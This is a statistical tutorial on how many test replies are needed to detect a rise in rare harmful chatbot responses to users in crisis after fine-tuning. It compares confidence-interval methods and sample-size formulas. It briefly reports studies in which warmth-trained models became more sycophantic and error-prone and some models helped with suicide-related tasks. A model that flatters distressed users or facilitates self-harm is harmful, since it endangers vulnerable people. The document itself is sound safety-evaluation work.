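# Statistical power for detecting rare harmful replies to distressed users after fine-tuning

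## Crisis replies, fine-tuning and how rare the harm is

Chatbots built on large language models receive messages from people who are thinking about suicide, have hurt themselves or are otherwise in acute distress. Recent models answer almost all of these messages without doing harm, but the share of harmful answers can change when a developer trains a model further, for instance to make it friendlier or fit it to a product. The usual way to check whether harmful answers have become more common is to send the same test messages to the model before and after the training and count the harmful answers from each version. When fewer than one answer in a hundred is harmful, those counts are tiny, and the main limit on the comparison is its statistical power, the probability that it detects a real rise of a given size.

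Suppose a tester finds one harmful reply among 500 collected from a model before fine-tuning, and three among 500 collected afterward. The rate in the sample has tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but an increase like this would often arise by chance. If fine-tuning made no difference, each of the four harmful replies was equally likely to come from either model, and the chance that at least three came from the fine-tuned model is 5 in 16, or about 31%.

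Now suppose that the training did do damage, and that the true rates are 0.3% before and 0.6% after. In 500 replies from each model the tester should expect 1.5 harmful replies from the first and 3 from the second. Chance moves both numbers around, and in about 32% of such tests the retrained model would show no more harmful replies than the original. The harm has doubled, and nearly a third of testers would see no change or an improvement. (Both calculations treat the replies as independent of one another, which is not quite true of several replies to the same message.)

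A *crisis prompt* is a message or conversation in which a user shows acute distress, such as suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A *harmful reply* is one that meets a written criterion of active harm, such as encouraging self-harm. The *harm rate* is the probability that a reply to a crisis prompt is harmful. It is defined only for a stated set of prompts and a stated *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text. The *original model* and the *fine-tuned model* are the same model before and after fine-tuning, and a *regression* is a real rise in the harm rate between them.

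A *false alarm* is a conclusion that the harm rate rose when it did not, and a *missed regression* is a failure to detect a rise that did occur. *Power* is the probability that a test will detect a rise of a given size. A test with 80% power for a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% would catch that rise in 80 of every 100 repetitions. With 500 replies per model, a tester would almost certainly notice a jump from 0.3% to 5% but would usually miss a rise to 0.4%. A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the sample by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%.

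### Why fine-tuning can change crisis replies

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that it computes with billions of numerical weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a new, usually much smaller set of examples, adjusting the weights to make replies like those in the examples more probable. Because the model uses the same weights for every subject, fine-tuning it on cooking or customer service can shift the probabilities of its replies to crisis prompts, even if none of the examples involves a distressed person.

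Training for tone is a particular worry because a habit of agreeing with users and validating their feelings, though pleasant in a companion, is dangerous when a user is voicing hopelessness. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) provides the most careful evidence that a change of tone alters substance. The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o and a small Llama model with 8 billion weights. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on the same questions, which covered trivia, common falsehoods, disinformation and medical exam material.

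The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise, adjusted for differences between tasks and models, was 7.43 points, below the "10 to 30" in the paper's abstract. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the question came with a sentence expressing sadness, and to 11 points when it came with a mistaken belief stated by the user.

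Any fine-tuning might have had this effect, so as a control Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a curt, neutral style. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points worse to 13 points better than the originals', which suggests that the warmth in the training data was the cause. Warmth training hardly changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop of 8.6 points for the smallest model on one of them. The warm models also refused openly harmful requests about as often as before.

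That last result makes a large loss of safeguards unlikely, but the requests were not messages from people in distress, and "about as often" is compatible with a shift of a fraction of a point. The average effect that Ibrahim and colleagues measured is about 25 times the rise from 0.3% to 0.6%. With 500 questions per task, they could clearly detect a change of seven or eight points, but not one of 0.3 points. The gap is smaller in relative terms. Errors grew by 60% on average, and by the most where the original models made the fewest. A 60% increase would bring a harm rate of 0.3% to 0.48%, but the experiment did not test whether harmful crisis replies grow in the same proportion.

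Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured harmful output directly. Their results are more mixed than the claim in their abstract that warmth training consistently weakens safety. They repeated the warm rewriting on four small open models and gave each one 300 harmful instructions. Compliance rose from 38.00% to 51.67% on SmolLM3-3B and from 40.33% to 49.00% on Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 95.67% to 56.33% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 60.67% to 36.00% on Mistral-7B. On another 265 prompts designed to provoke harmful output, the rate of harmful responses rose only for SmolLM3-3B.

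In a further experiment, they applied the warm rewriting to mental-health dialogues. This time compliance rose on Qwen and, slightly, on Mistral, but fell on SmolLM3-3B from 39.33% to 25.00%. The direction of the effect therefore depended on the model and the training data, so a developer cannot assume it in advance. The original Qwen model's compliance also differed by more than ten points between the two experiments (40.33% in one and 51.00% in the other), with no training in between.

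The prompts in these tests were requests for harmful content across many subjects, chosen because they tend to get past models' safeguards, and the scoring counted any reply without a recognisable refusal as harmful. The baseline rates therefore run to tens of percent, and none of them is a harm rate in the sense used here. One small result does resemble the problem of the 500 replies. Cheung and Yang built a safer training set, in which blunt and sceptical users receive warm, calming answers, and compared it with ordinary warmth training in a pilot of 50 multi-turn attacks. The attacks succeeded 6% of the time (three of 50) against the ordinary warm model and 2% of the time (one of 50) against theirs. Cheung and Yang rightly called the difference underpowered.

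### Active harm and missing help

A reply to someone in crisis can do active harm, for instance by encouraging self-harm, or it can omit help the person needed, such as a crisis line number. A tester should count these failures separately because omissions are common and active harm is rare. In a pooled count, nearly all the failures will be omissions, so even a doubling of active harm will barely change the total.

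Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, published *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test of 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation, and each had its own list of things a good reply should do. Of the replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis, 35.3% missed at least one of the actions that the clinicians had specified for getting the person to help. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

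Rein and colleagues checked 200 of the incomplete cases that make up the 35.3%, by hand and machine with the models' names hidden, and found some route to human help in 94.5% of them. The typical fault was generic or incomplete guidance. In 18% the final reply offered no route, and in 5.5% there was none anywhere in the conversation. Taking 5.5% of 35.3% gives roughly 2% of recognised crises in which the user got no pointer to help.

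The same models were much better at avoiding harm than at actively helping. The median model satisfied 94.5% of the weighted criteria on avoiding harmful content, against 46.0% of those on calming the situation. The remaining 5.5% on harmful content is a share of weighted criteria rather than a rate of harmful replies, since a single reply may meet some criteria and fail others.

The largest body of recent evidence on active harm comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published an evaluation of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The models held more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newer models almost never endorsed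 or facilitated suicide. The remaining cases tended to occur when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping with a farewell note or with a story about suicide whose details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Whether such a story counts as a harmful reply depends on the written criterion, and Transluce describes the creative writing as a grey area.

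Finding that harm "almost never" occurred across 50,000 conversations is strong evidence about recent models as a group, but weaker evidence about any one of them. If the conversations were spread evenly, each variant would have about 650. A variant that did harm in 0.3% of its conversations would have about a one in seven chance of producing no harmful replies in 650 conversations.

### How often models give harmful replies

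*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to report harm rates for each model with enough replies to make small percentages meaningful. The researchers took 2,044 user messages from 12 public collections of mental-health text and sent each message three times to each of five models, which gave 6,132 replies per model and 30,660 in all. The judge model, gpt-4o-mini, graded every reply three times on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). A reply counted as harmful only if it got the lowest grade all three times.

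Psychologists, practitioners and people with experience of mental illness wrote the scale, which mostly separates active harm from omission. For suicidal thoughts, the lowest grade is for replies that encourage suicide, present it as a solution, dismiss the person's distress or give unsafe information. It also covers replies that overlook signs that a user is under age, which is closer to an omission. A caring reply that leaves out the crisis line and the suggestion to seek help gets a 3. The distinction matters a good deal in the results for gpt-4o-mini, where 1.14% of replies to messages about suicidal thoughts were harmful and 26.93% fell in the middle band, often because the model apologised, declined to help and pointed vaguely to a professional.

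Across all the messages, the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% to 2.79%, depending on the model. These figures understate the risk to people in crisis, because 60.2% of the messages showed no crisis. The range was 0.35% to 6.40% for the 380 messages with suicidal thoughts and 1.20% to 17.51% for the 139 about self-harm. In the table below, the column for all crisis messages was recalculated from the published percentages and message counts. It covers the 813 messages in the six crisis categories, which include panic attacks, substance abuse and violent thoughts.

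| Model | All messages | All crisis messages | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.26% | 0.4% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.47% | 1.0% | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0.51% | 0.8% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| llama-4-scout | 0.80% | 1.9% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| grok-4-fast | 2.79% | 6.4% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The choice of messages can change which model looks safer. gpt-4o-mini looks slightly safer than deepseek-v3.2 over all messages but worse over crisis messages. The counts are also small. The 0.26% for gpt-5-nano represents 16 harmful replies, 7 of which went to people who were not in crisis. For those people, the scale gives the lowest grade only to replies that wrongly assume a crisis or are themselves distressing. Only the other 9 replies count toward the harm rate as defined here.

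These models are also old. OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in July 2024, and the other four date from 2025. Given what Transluce found, the best models of late 2026 probably do better, at least on messages where the crisis is obvious. A harm rate of 0.3% for an original model is close to the rate for the safest of the five on suicidal thoughts, and may be high for a current model. Lower rates make the statistical problem harder, because a tester needs more replies to see any harm.

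Whether rates this low deserve so much effort depends on how many people write to chatbots in a crisis. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that these figures could change materially because small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare.

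On a service with 100 million weekly users and the same share of people at risk, 150,000 users would show such signs each week. If each received only one reply to a crisis prompt, a harm rate of 0.3% would mean 450 harmful replies a week, and a rate of 0.6% would mean 900. The actual numbers could be higher, because people in distress usually send more than one message, or lower, because everyday messages may be easier to answer well than test prompts. Either way, a developer who compared 500 replies from each model could release the worse one without seeing any warning.

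Tests of that size are common. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, complain that published safety evaluations typically use fewer than a few hundred prompts, and that most do not report enough repeated runs to detect rare but clinically serious failures. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot and has an interest in how others test such products, but their point about rare failures follows from the arithmetic. Even Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, with far more replies than most, could not estimate the lowest rates precisely. The 0.35% rate for gpt-5-nano on suicidal thoughts comes from 4 harmful replies in 1,140, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14% to 0.90%, which includes both 0.3% and 0.6%.

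## Confidence intervals when there are few or no harmful replies

The range from 0.14% to 0.90% for gpt-5-nano comes from one of several formulas that turn a count of harmful replies into a confidence interval. All of them start from the binomial model. A tester collects a fixed number of replies, n, each reply is harmful with the same probability p, and no reply affects another. The probability of exactly k harmful replies is then

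n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

At a harm rate of 0.3%, a sample of 500 replies has a 22% chance of containing no harmful replies, 33% of one, 25% of two, 13% of three and 7% of four or more.

Real tests don't fit these assumptions perfectly. Some prompts are more likely than others to draw a harmful reply, but the interval still holds if the tester picks prompts at random from a large pool and takes one reply to each, because p is then the average over the pool. A tester who stops at the first harmful reply no longer has a fixed n. The 1,140 replies from gpt-5-nano include three to each message, so they are not fully independent and the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

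### Why the textbook interval fails

The usual interval for a proportion, which statisticians call the Wald interval, takes the observed rate p̂ = k/n and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. When counts of harmful replies are mostly zero, one or two, they cluster near zero and trail off only toward higher values, so a bell curve describes them poorly.

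For one harmful reply in 500, the formula gives an interval of −0.19% to 0.59%, and for three in 500 it gives −0.08% to 1.28%. A harm rate can't be negative, but the lower limit falls below zero whenever a test of ordinary size finds one to three harmful replies. When the test finds none, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never gives a harmful reply.

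Cutting the interval off at zero hides its negative values but does not improve its coverage, which is the share of repeated studies whose interval contains the true rate. With a true rate of 0.3% and 500 replies, the binomial formula gives the nominal 95% Wald interval a coverage of about 78%. Nearly all the misses are tests that found no harmful replies. Doubling the test to 1,000 replies raises the coverage only to 80%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this erratic coverage is much more persistent than statisticians had appreciated, and that the usual textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe are unreliable.

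The Wald interval is nevertheless common in tests of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) evaluated it in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 test results at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. The Wald and bootstrap intervals both contained the true accuracy much less often than they should have. The bootstrap resamples the observed results many times to see how much the average varies. If every observed reply is harmless, every resample is too, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. On a real test of 20 questions about using software tools, some of the Wald intervals extended beyond the range from 0 to 100% and others had zero width.

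Bowyer and colleagues warn against the Wald interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions but accept it for tests with thousands. That threshold is too low for rare harm. They spread their simulated accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, so only about one in a hundred was below 1%. At very low rates, the number of harmful replies matters more than the total number of replies, so their warning also applies to a test of 1,000 replies with three harmful ones.

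### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals

Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. The Wald interval uses a standard error calculated at the observed rate, which is why it collapses when that rate is zero. Wilson instead considered every possible true rate p and calculated the standard error at that p. The interval consists of all the values of p that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors of the observed rate:

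|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits. With z = 1.96, they are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 4 harmful replies in 1,140, the observed rate p̂ is 0.351%. The formula puts the centre of the interval at 0.518% and the half-width at 0.381 percentage points, which gives the published interval of 0.14% to 0.90%. The interval correctly extends further above the observed rate than below it, because the observed rate is close to zero and a rate cannot be negative.

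The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which four or more harmful replies would turn up in 2.5% of tests, and its upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would turn up in 2.5%. Solving for these rates numerically gives 0.10% and 0.90%. The interval is guaranteed at least 95% coverage at any true rate, but it is usually wider than it needs to be.

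The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the tester believes about the harm rate before seeing the data, and updates it with the number of harmful replies. The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution (one of a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1) with both parameters equal to ½. After k harmful replies in n, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 4 harmful replies in 1,140, that is 0.12% to 0.83%. Bowyer and colleagues instead use a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This gives 0.14% to 0.90%, the same as the Wilson interval to two decimals.

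The table compares the four methods on these counts and on a test with no harmful replies out of 520. It also gives their actual coverage in tests of 500 replies, calculated from the binomial formula at the running example's two harm rates. By convention, the Jeffreys lower limit is 0% when the count is zero.

| Interval | 4 harmful in 1,140 | 0 harmful in 520 | Coverage at a true 0.3% | Coverage at a true 0.6% |
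|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.01% to 0.69% | 0% to 0% | 78% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0.14% to 0.90% | 0% to 0.73% | 93% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.10% to 0.90% | 0% to 0.71% | 98% | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 0.12% to 0.83% | 0% to 0.48% | 98% | 92% |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. For larger samples they recommend the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds about two harmful and two harmless replies to the data and then applies the Wald formula. Its lower limit can fall below zero when there are very few harmful replies, so it suits rare harm poorly even in a large test. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they consider too wide.

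The Wilson interval is a sensible default for reporting a harm rate. Clopper-Pearson is better when someone will rely on the limit as a guarantee, such as when claiming that the harm rate is below some ceiling. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) start from Clopper-Pearson for this reason in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, where they bound the probability of harmful output to a single fixed prompt. They note as a weakness that its lower limit stays at zero until the first harmful reply and then jumps.

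The Jeffreys interval works well with a handful of harmful replies and suits a tester who wants to combine the result with other evidence. With no harmful replies, it gives the lowest upper limit of the three, which is a drawback in a safety test because it can understate the risk. The upper limit after 500 replies with no harm is 0.50%, so if a model's true rate is 0.6%, the interval misses it every time the test finds no harmful replies.

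*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a test of models that control robots, prefers Wilson to Clopper-Pearson because it is tighter, but in the table the Wilson interval is 0.02 points wider when the count is zero. This difference matters much less than whether an interval is reported at all. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found no harmful replies among gpt-5-nano's 63 replies to messages about violent thoughts, compared with 0.35% for suicidal thoughts. This is weak evidence that the model does better on violent thoughts, because the Wilson interval there reaches 5.75%, more than six times the upper limit for suicidal thoughts.

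### What a clean result is worth

When no reply is harmful, a tester can find an upper limit without a computer. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n replies are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it as valid for more than 30 patients.

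For 0 in 520, the rule gives 3/520, or 0.58%, and the exact equation gives 0.57%. The table lists 0.71% for the same data because a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side, which changes the rule's numerator from 3 to 3.7. Either convention is defensible if the tester states which one was used. For 0 in 500, the rule gives 0.6%, so a fine-tuned model that produced no harmful replies in the test could still have twice the original model's harm rate of 0.3%.

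A Bayesian tester who finds no harmful replies should choose the prior carefully, because there is so little data to outweigh it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers here. For 0 in 520, the one-sided 95% limit is 0.57% with a uniform prior and 0.37% with the Jeffreys prior. The paper recommends a prior based on what is already known. For crisis replies, that could be the rates measured in similar models. Almost any such prior would be more realistic than a uniform one, which assigns a 50% chance that more than half of a model's replies are harmful.

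Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to public safety tests. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful replies in 520 independent trials 59% of the time. To bring the chance of seeing no harmful replies below 5%, a tester would need nearly 3,000 replies, or 299 if the model's harm rate were 1%.

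Kaur mainly asks how much a result with no harmful replies should change anyone's beliefs about the harm rate. Kaur measures this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under a higher harm rate divided by its probability under a lower one. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 favours the lower rate. In most of Kaur's calculations the higher rate is twice the lower, so each harmful reply doubles the ratio and each harmless reply reduces it very slightly.

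Suppose 520 replies are used to compare two possible rates of harmful replies, 0.1% and 0.05%. Finding no harmful replies is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, which is barely evidence at all. Finding one is 1.54 times as probable under the higher rate, so it is stronger evidence. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, finding none is about 14 times as probable under the lower rate and is stronger evidence than finding one. When the higher rate is double the lower, as in both examples, the two results are equally strong evidence if the higher rate is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of replies. For 520 replies, that is 0.133%. Above twice that rate, a single harmful reply also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would be expected to produce more than one on average.

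The running example falls in this last range. With 500 replies, finding no harmful ones is 4.5 times as probable at a harm rate of 0.3% as at 0.6%. One harmful reply favours 0.3% by a factor of 2.2, and two barely favour either rate. Three favour 0.6%, but only by a factor of 1.8. A tester who initially thought the two rates were equally likely would still give 0.6% a probability of 18% after finding no harmful replies.

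According to Kaur, how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing the worse model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates are equally likely beforehand, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower must fall to 0.01. For 0.6% against 0.3%, that takes about 1,530 replies with no harmful ones, but a model with a true rate of 0.3% would produce such a run only about 1% of the time. The two figures match because, when one rate is double the other, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is almost exactly the probability that the better model produces one. Stronger evidence therefore requires a clean run that even an acceptable model is less likely to produce. Kaur's sample sizes are useful for judging a clean result after the fact, but they are a poor basis for planning a test of a model that is known to do harm occasionally.

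Kaur also separates the harm rate from whether a model can produce a certain harmful reply at all. One reproducible example is strong evidence that it can, and no number of harmless replies can rule out the possibility.

### Intervals for the change between two models

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, a tester needs a confidence interval for the change in the rate of harmful replies. Comparing the two models' upper limits does not provide one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing options by the rule of three can produce incoherent assessments. Suppose the original model gave 2,000 replies and the fine-tuned model gave 500, none of them harmful. The rule gives upper limits of 0.15% and 0.6%, a fourfold difference that comes entirely from the number of replies tested.

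The Wald method extends to a difference between two rates, and its faults come with it. If neither model produces a harmful reply, the interval for the difference runs from zero to zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage on small samples was far below the intended level, and they mention the interval that Robert Newcombe recommended in 1998 as a better choice. Newcombe's method starts from the Wilson limits for each model. Write r₀ and r₁ for the observed rates of the original and fine-tuned models, l₀ and u₀ for the original's Wilson limits, and l₁ and u₁ for the fine-tuned model's. The limits for the difference are

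lower: (r₁ − r₀) − √((r₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − r₀)²)

upper: (r₁ − r₀) + √((u₁ − r₁)² + (r₀ − l₀)²)

The smallest plausible rise occurs when the fine-tuned model's true rate is near the bottom of its range and the original's is near the top, so the lower limit uses the distance from each model's estimate to that end of its range. It combines the two distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because chance is unlikely to push both estimates far off in opposite directions at once.

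Alan Agresti and Brian Caffo proposed a simpler method in 2000. The tester adds one harmful and one harmless reply to each model's results, then applies the Wald formula for a difference. If there is one harmful reply in 500 before fine-tuning and three in 500 after it, the observed rise is 0.4 percentage points. Newcombe's interval runs from −0.61 to +1.56 points, and the Agresti-Caffo interval from −0.55 to +1.35. If neither model gives a harmful reply in 500, Newcombe's interval is ±0.76 points and the Agresti-Caffo interval is ±0.55. Agresti-Caffo is easy to calculate by hand, but Newcombe's interval is the safer choice when harm is this rare because it reflects the asymmetry of the uncertainty.

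Both methods treat the two sets of replies as independent. If the tester sends the same prompts to both models, a paired analysis can be more precise, because each prompt's difficulty affects both results and partly cancels out. For such comparisons, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts where exactly one model gave a harmful reply.

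Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian comparison for small samples. The tester draws thousands of possible harm rates for each model from its updated distribution and calculates the differences between them. With uniform priors, if the original model gives one harmful reply in 500 and the fine-tuned model gives three in 500, the probability that the fine-tuned model is worse is about 81%. This sounds more decisive than Newcombe's interval, but it is based on the same four harmful replies. It also depends on a prior under which the models are unrelated, although one is a modified copy of the other, and harm is as likely to fall as to rise.

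Many people find a ratio ("harm doubled") easier to grasp than a difference ("harm rose by 0.3 points"). The usual interval for a ratio is calculated from its logarithm, whose standard error is approximately √(1/k₀ + 1/k₁) when harm rates are small. Here k₀ and k₁ are the numbers of harmful replies from the two models. If the models give one and three harmful replies in samples of equal size, the ratio is 3 and the interval runs from about 0.3 to 29.

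If the original model gave no harmful replies, the ratio and its standard error both require division by zero, so neither can be calculated. Zero counts affect some of the results in Stamatis and colleagues' comparison of the chatbot Ash with other models. They report odds ratios, which are almost the same as ratios of rates when harm is rare. In one category GPT-5 gave no harmful replies, and the table lists an odds ratio of 0.00 with a p-value of 1.000. The ratio alone suggests an extreme difference between the chatbots, but the p-value means that the data contain no evidence of any difference. One odds ratio for DeepSeek V3 is listed as undefined, which happens when neither model gave a harmful reply.

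A common remedy for zero counts is to add a small number to every count, but the resulting ratio depends heavily on the number chosen. If the fine-tuned model gives three harmful replies and the original model gives none in equal samples, adding ½ produces a ratio of 7 and adding 1 produces a ratio of 4. Applying Clopper-Pearson to the fine-tuned model's share of the harmful replies, three out of three, reflects the uncertainty better. It shows that the data are compatible with any ratio above about 0.4, with no upper limit. The difference between the two rates can be calculated even when a count is zero, so a tester should report it first and add the ratio only when both models have produced several harmful replies.

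Two models' rates of harmful replies can differ significantly even when their separate 95% intervals overlap, so the comparison should use an interval for the difference. Suppose a larger test finds 15 harmful replies in 5,000 before fine-tuning and 30 in 5,000 after it. The Wilson intervals, 0.18% to 0.49% and 0.42% to 0.86%, overlap. But Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 0.58 percentage points and excludes zero, so the data show a rise. When the two estimates have equal standard errors, their separate intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart. The interval for the difference excludes zero at about 2.77, because the errors of two independent estimates partly offset each other.

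*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from language models, uses a different shortcut that has the opposite flaw. It treats a model as distinguishable from a group of leading models when the lower end of the model's Wilson interval is above the group's estimated rate, which ignores the uncertainty in the group's rate. Chance alone often produces a split such as three harmful replies in 500 against one in 500, but this rule would count the two as distinguishable because the lower Wilson limit for three is 0.204% and the observed rate for one is 0.2%.

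A confidence interval for the difference between two harm rates can include zero without showing that the rates are equal, even if the interval is calculated properly. For one harmful reply in 500 against three in 500, Newcombe's interval includes zero, but it also includes a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% and a rise of 1.5 percentage points.

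## How many replies are needed to detect a change

Before collecting any replies, a tester can calculate how many are needed to detect a given rise in the rate of harmful replies. The calculation needs the original model's harm rate, the smallest rise worth detecting, the acceptable chance of a false alarm and the desired power. Most researchers set the last two at 5% and 80%. The calculations below assume that replies are independent. If a tester takes several replies to each prompt, the number needed is multiplied by the design effect, which the next section explains.

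### The sample-size formula

Let p₀ be the original model's harm rate and p₁ the fine-tuned model's, and suppose each model gives n replies. If a harmful reply counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, a single reply has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n replies divides the variance by n, and the variances of two independent averages add when one is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the difference between the observed rates is therefore

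SE = √([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n)

The tester reports a change if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the true rates are equal, this happens 5% of the time, split evenly between apparent increases and decreases.

When there is a real rise, the observed differences scatter around that rise instead of around zero. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, the true rise must be 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a bell curve lies to the right of the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true rise must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

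n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% takes about 7,800 replies from each model. The squared term is 7.85, the two variances add up to 0.008955 and the squared rise is 0.000009, so the calculation is 7.85 × 0.008955 / 0.000009.

| Original rate | Fine-tuned rate | Replies per model | Expected harmful replies from both models |
|---|---|---|---|
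| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 71 |
| 0.3% | 0.4% | 54,700 | 383 |
| 0.3% | 0.45% | 26,100 | 195 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,800 | 70 |
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 2,600 | 31 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 69 |

The size of the rise matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a tripling of the original 0.3% rate takes a third as many replies as detecting a doubling, while detecting a rise of one third takes seven times as many. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula and increases the number of replies needed to detect a doubling from 7,800 to about 10,500.

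A developer may already have many replies from the original model, but these only partly reduce the number of new replies needed. Even if the developer knew that the original rate was exactly 0.3%, they would still need about 5,200 replies from the fine-tuned model, because its measured rate varies randomly from sample to sample.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version of the formula for language model tests, with extra terms for models that answer the same questions and for repeated answers. Miller's worked example requires 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, and Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The rise from 0.3% to 0.6% is a tenth of that difference, which on its own would multiply the requirement by 100. But because rare outcomes vary less, the variance here is about 12 times smaller than in Miller's example,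 so the test needs to be about eight times as large.

### The rule of 70 harmful replies

The three doublings in the table need very different numbers of replies, but each yields about 70 harmful ones. When harm is rare, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so the two variances add up to roughly p₀ + p₁. If the fine-tuned model's rate is r times the original's, the expected number of harmful replies from both models together is

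n(p₀ + p₁) ≈ 7.85 × [(r + 1) / (r − 1)]²

The total number of harmful replies needed across both models does not depend on the original harm rate. Detecting a doubling (r = 2) takes 7.85 × 9, or about 70. Detecting a tripling takes 31, and detecting a 50% increase takes 196. A halving takes the same 70 as a doubling, because it is the same comparison with the two models swapped.

If 70 harmful replies come from two models, one of which gives them twice as often as the other, about 47 should come from the worse model and 23 from the better one. The standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is roughly the square root of their total, or 8.4. The expected difference is therefore about 2.8 standard deviations, as the formula requires.

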